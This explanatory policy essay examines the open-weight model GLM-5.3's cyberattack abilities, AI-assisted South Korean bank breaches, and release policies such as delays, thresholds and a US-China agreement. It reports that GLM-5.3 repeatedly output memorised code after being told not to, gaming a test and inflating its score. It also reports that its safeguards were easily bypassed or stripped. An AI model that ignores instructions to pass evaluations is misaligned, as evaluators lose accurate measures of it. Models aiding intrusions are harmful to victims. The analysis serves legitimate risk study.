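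Later that month Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large advance. It reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

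In a more realistic test, Irregular, an AI security company, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios based on actual incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. It refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, as Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Because a single success was enough for a scenario to count, three out of thirteen is not the model's success rate. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

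Estimates differ on how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models in cyber ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's combined cyber index, which would place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, shortly before Mythos Preview. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed, so it matters whether GLM-5.3 has matched it. GLM-5.3 may have done so at writing exploits while remaining weaker at other cyber tasks. Before GLM-5.3 came out, UK AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

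The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded in November that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. If Barry's index is right, that conclusion is fair for writing exploits but too strong for cyber skills in general. The committees' fifth finding is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that these models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may miss.

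Irregular's results give the second part some support. In one set of tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. In another, it had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code, and memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined. This didn't break the rules of the second set, but the model's score may overstate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar code. Irregular has also seen closed models draw on memorised code, so an evaluator would have to check for this whatever the model's country of origin.

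### The South Korean breaches

On 30 September 2026 news broke that hackers had got into several South Korean banks. Two weeks later the country's financial regulator counted 16 affected firms, including payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses, and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, 2026). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, but KB Kookmin Bank reported only 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026).

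After the cyberattacks, demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell 3 percent in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion, according to Park's *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). Some of the drop may be unrelated to the attacks, since the first figure is from the last day of a quarter.

Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese open-source program that automates the search for weaknesses in a network and plans a way in. Companies use such programs to test their own defences. The security company CrowdStrike said the attacker had run ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and had used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, in separate sessions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese speaker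 who wanted money, while the police did not yet know whether the attacker was one person or a group.

South Korea's president said people could now use AI to hack easily without specialised skills, as Smalley reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). He may be right in general, but nobody had identified the attacker in the bank hacks, so nobody could say how much skill the models had replaced.

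### Marginal risk

The breaches show that an attacker used open-weight models, which is different from showing that the attacker needed them. The usual way to separate the two is to estimate marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

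The second term, the baseline, includes older open models as well as closed models and ordinary tools.

Releasing GLM-5.3's weights probably added little risk in the Korean case. If Zhipu had never published them, the attacker would still have had ARTEX, DeepSeek's model and Grok 4.6. Many of the targets were also poorly secured. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, or 23 percent, and a patient hacker with older tools might have got into some of those firms too.

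Open weights as a group probably contributed more. xAI can monitor Grok for misuse, but nobody can monitor a copy of DeepSeek's model running on an attacker's own computer. Without capable open models, the attacker would have had to rely on services like Grok, at greater risk of discovery. Monitoring has limits, since attackers can open accounts under false names. And if the attacker used DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.3 through an API, withholding the weights would have made no difference.

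In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the marginal risk is high. He says most criminal groups have no single bottleneck, so tests of one skill miss what they gain from a model. A few people running a model privately could supervise teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in, with no provider watching. On this view, a weaker model that anyone can run privately may do more harm than a stronger one that Anthropic controls. The Korean case fits his description, although it also involved Grok, and one episode cannot show how common such attacks will become.

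Marginal risk has a weakness as a test for releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten successive releases each raise the expected harm by 10 percent. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor would find every increase small and approve all ten, after which the expected harm is

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. The International AI Safety Report warns about this kind of accumulation. A reviewer could compare each release with a fixed earlier date instead, but would then be blaming the tenth developer for risks that the first nine had created.

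These estimates are rough because hardly anyone has measured the quantities involved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones as an unresolved question.

### Defenders and outside inspectors

Defenders use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. After the Korean attacks, banks there hired specialists and started using AI tools to look for their own weak points.

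South Korean financial firms must keep their internal networks separate from the internet, but regulators are considering easing this rule so that firms can use AI for defence. Open-weight models have an advantage here because a bank can download one and run it inside its own network. That bank would need the rule eased less than one that had to send data to a closed service.

Defenders do not need the weights to be public, however. The organisations that worked with Mythos Preview got their results from a closed model, but Anthropic chose the participants, and a small savings bank in Busan might not be among them. A public release also helps attackers faster than defenders, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to install the fix on every machine.

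Publishing a model also lets outsiders inspect it. Irregular found the rule-breaking in the same file that Zhipu's users download and run. But the inspection came after the release. A corrected version of an open model helps only if downstream developers choose to install it, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and a criminal has no reason to do so.

The same problem affects safeguards. The House committees say anyone can strip them from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, so better safeguards would have stopped casual misuse but not a well-funded criminal group. Zhipu's decision to publish a model with these abilities therefore matters more than its poor results in Anthropic's tests.

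### The displacement argument

An American restriction on releases would not have stopped GLM-5.3, which came from a Chinese company already on the Entity List. An article in Lawfare describes keeping dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private systems, since everyone will eventually be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The advice about security is sound, but the delay matters too. Defenders made use of the roughly four months between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

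Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can increase the danger. He points out that computing power is scarce outside a few countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. Most governments therefore cannot train a leading model, and many organisations can build their own AI only by downloading somebody else's model. If they can no longer do so and nobody offers a supervised alternative, he expects employees to turn to unapproved tools, countries to depend more on foreign clouds, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI.

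His evidence is indirect. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Both examples show that people get round restrictions, but neither concerns a ban on weights. The survey is about public AI services, so a ban on open models might even increase the use that worries those leaders.

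The argument is strongest for legitimate users, such as a health ministry that, without a model it could run on its own servers, would send patients' data to a foreign company. It is weaker for attackers, who would avoid supervision anyway. Regulators already can't see how a privately run open model is used, so they would lose little information if its user switched to an illicit copy.

Gomes would keep weights open and put the controls in the chips, which could check what they are running and limit large unapproved jobs. He supports an international body with a role like the nuclear inspectorate's. Chips already in use have no such controls, and he acknowledges that the transition would be hard. Small models on ordinary computers would be especially hard to cover. His proposal might help in the 2030s, but it could not have affected the attack on Shinhan Bank.

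### Testing before release

A less drastic policy is to test a model before deciding whether it should be released. This already happens to some extent. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot had no duty to wait, and neither government could have stopped the release. The US government would also have struggled to stop an American laboratory.

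Tests achieve little unless someone has decided in advance which results would block a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that British and American agencies regard restricting a release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for acting on a worrying result.

The same paper describes OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before release, OpenAI tested the model on practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading models were within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well, so the marginal risk looked low, and OpenAI published the weights. The same results would have counted heavily against publication under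 a rule that barred the release of any model close to expert level.

### Delaying the weights

A developer can also release a model in stages. On 14 August Zhipu said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Vetted security partners got access first. Zhipu then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploits, and they have set no date for lifting that requirement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Zhipu's announcement by warning about open models whose hacking skills are near the state of the art.

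Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but large organisations often take longer to install an update. The safeguards were still easy to bypass when Anthropic tested them. A longer delay would give defenders more time, and developers could probably afford it if they sold access in the meantime, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2. Further delay doesn't help defenders once someone else publishes an equally capable model.

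### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, only models that can do something specific and dangerous would be delayed or banned. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. It notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Such thresholds would need a wider margin of safety than those for closed models, because developers cannot add most protections after publishing a model. The framework bases that margin on who might misuse the model, what it would enable them to do, where people will run it and how well society could withstand an attack.

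Regulators would also have to choose between a fixed threshold and one that moves with the models already available. A fixed threshold might block every model that can reliably build exploits without human help. This rule is predictable, but after GLM-5.3 it would block weaker American models while the stronger Chinese one stayed online. A moving threshold would block only models clearly more dangerous than any available open one. This avoids pointless restrictions but allows the gradual accumulation in the ten-release example. For hacking, a moving threshold makes more sense now, since defenders can prepare for abilities that attackers already have. For biological weapons, a fixed threshold is easier to justify, because a society cannot protect its population against them in a few weeks.

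### An understanding between Washington and Beijing

Only an agreement that covers Chinese developers would deal with the next model like GLM-5.3. The dialogue on AI that the US and Chinese governments agreed to open in late September 2026 would be a natural place to discuss one. Both governments have reason to worry about models with unusual hacking skills, as Washington's June order to Anthropic and Beijing's draft controls show.

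An agreement between the United States and China not to publish the weights of dangerous models would be easier to verify than most agreements about AI, because publication, unlike training, can't be kept secret. Each government would notice a violation the same day, but by then the weights would be public and it could only retaliate. The two governments would also have to agree on tests for dangerous capabilities, and each might suspect the other of using the tests to learn about its best models.

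If the United States and China both banned the publication of models above a certain level of capability, China would give up more, because American companies already keep their most capable models closed. Beijing would probably want something in return, perhaps a concession on chips. A common waiting period would be an easier first step. Each government could require its developers to give defenders in both countries access to any model with strong hacking skills eight weeks before publishing it. Zhipu would then have to wait six weeks longer than it did for GLM-5.3. Laboratories in France or Abu Dhabi could still publish without waiting, but so far they have not released an open model as capable as GLM-5.3.
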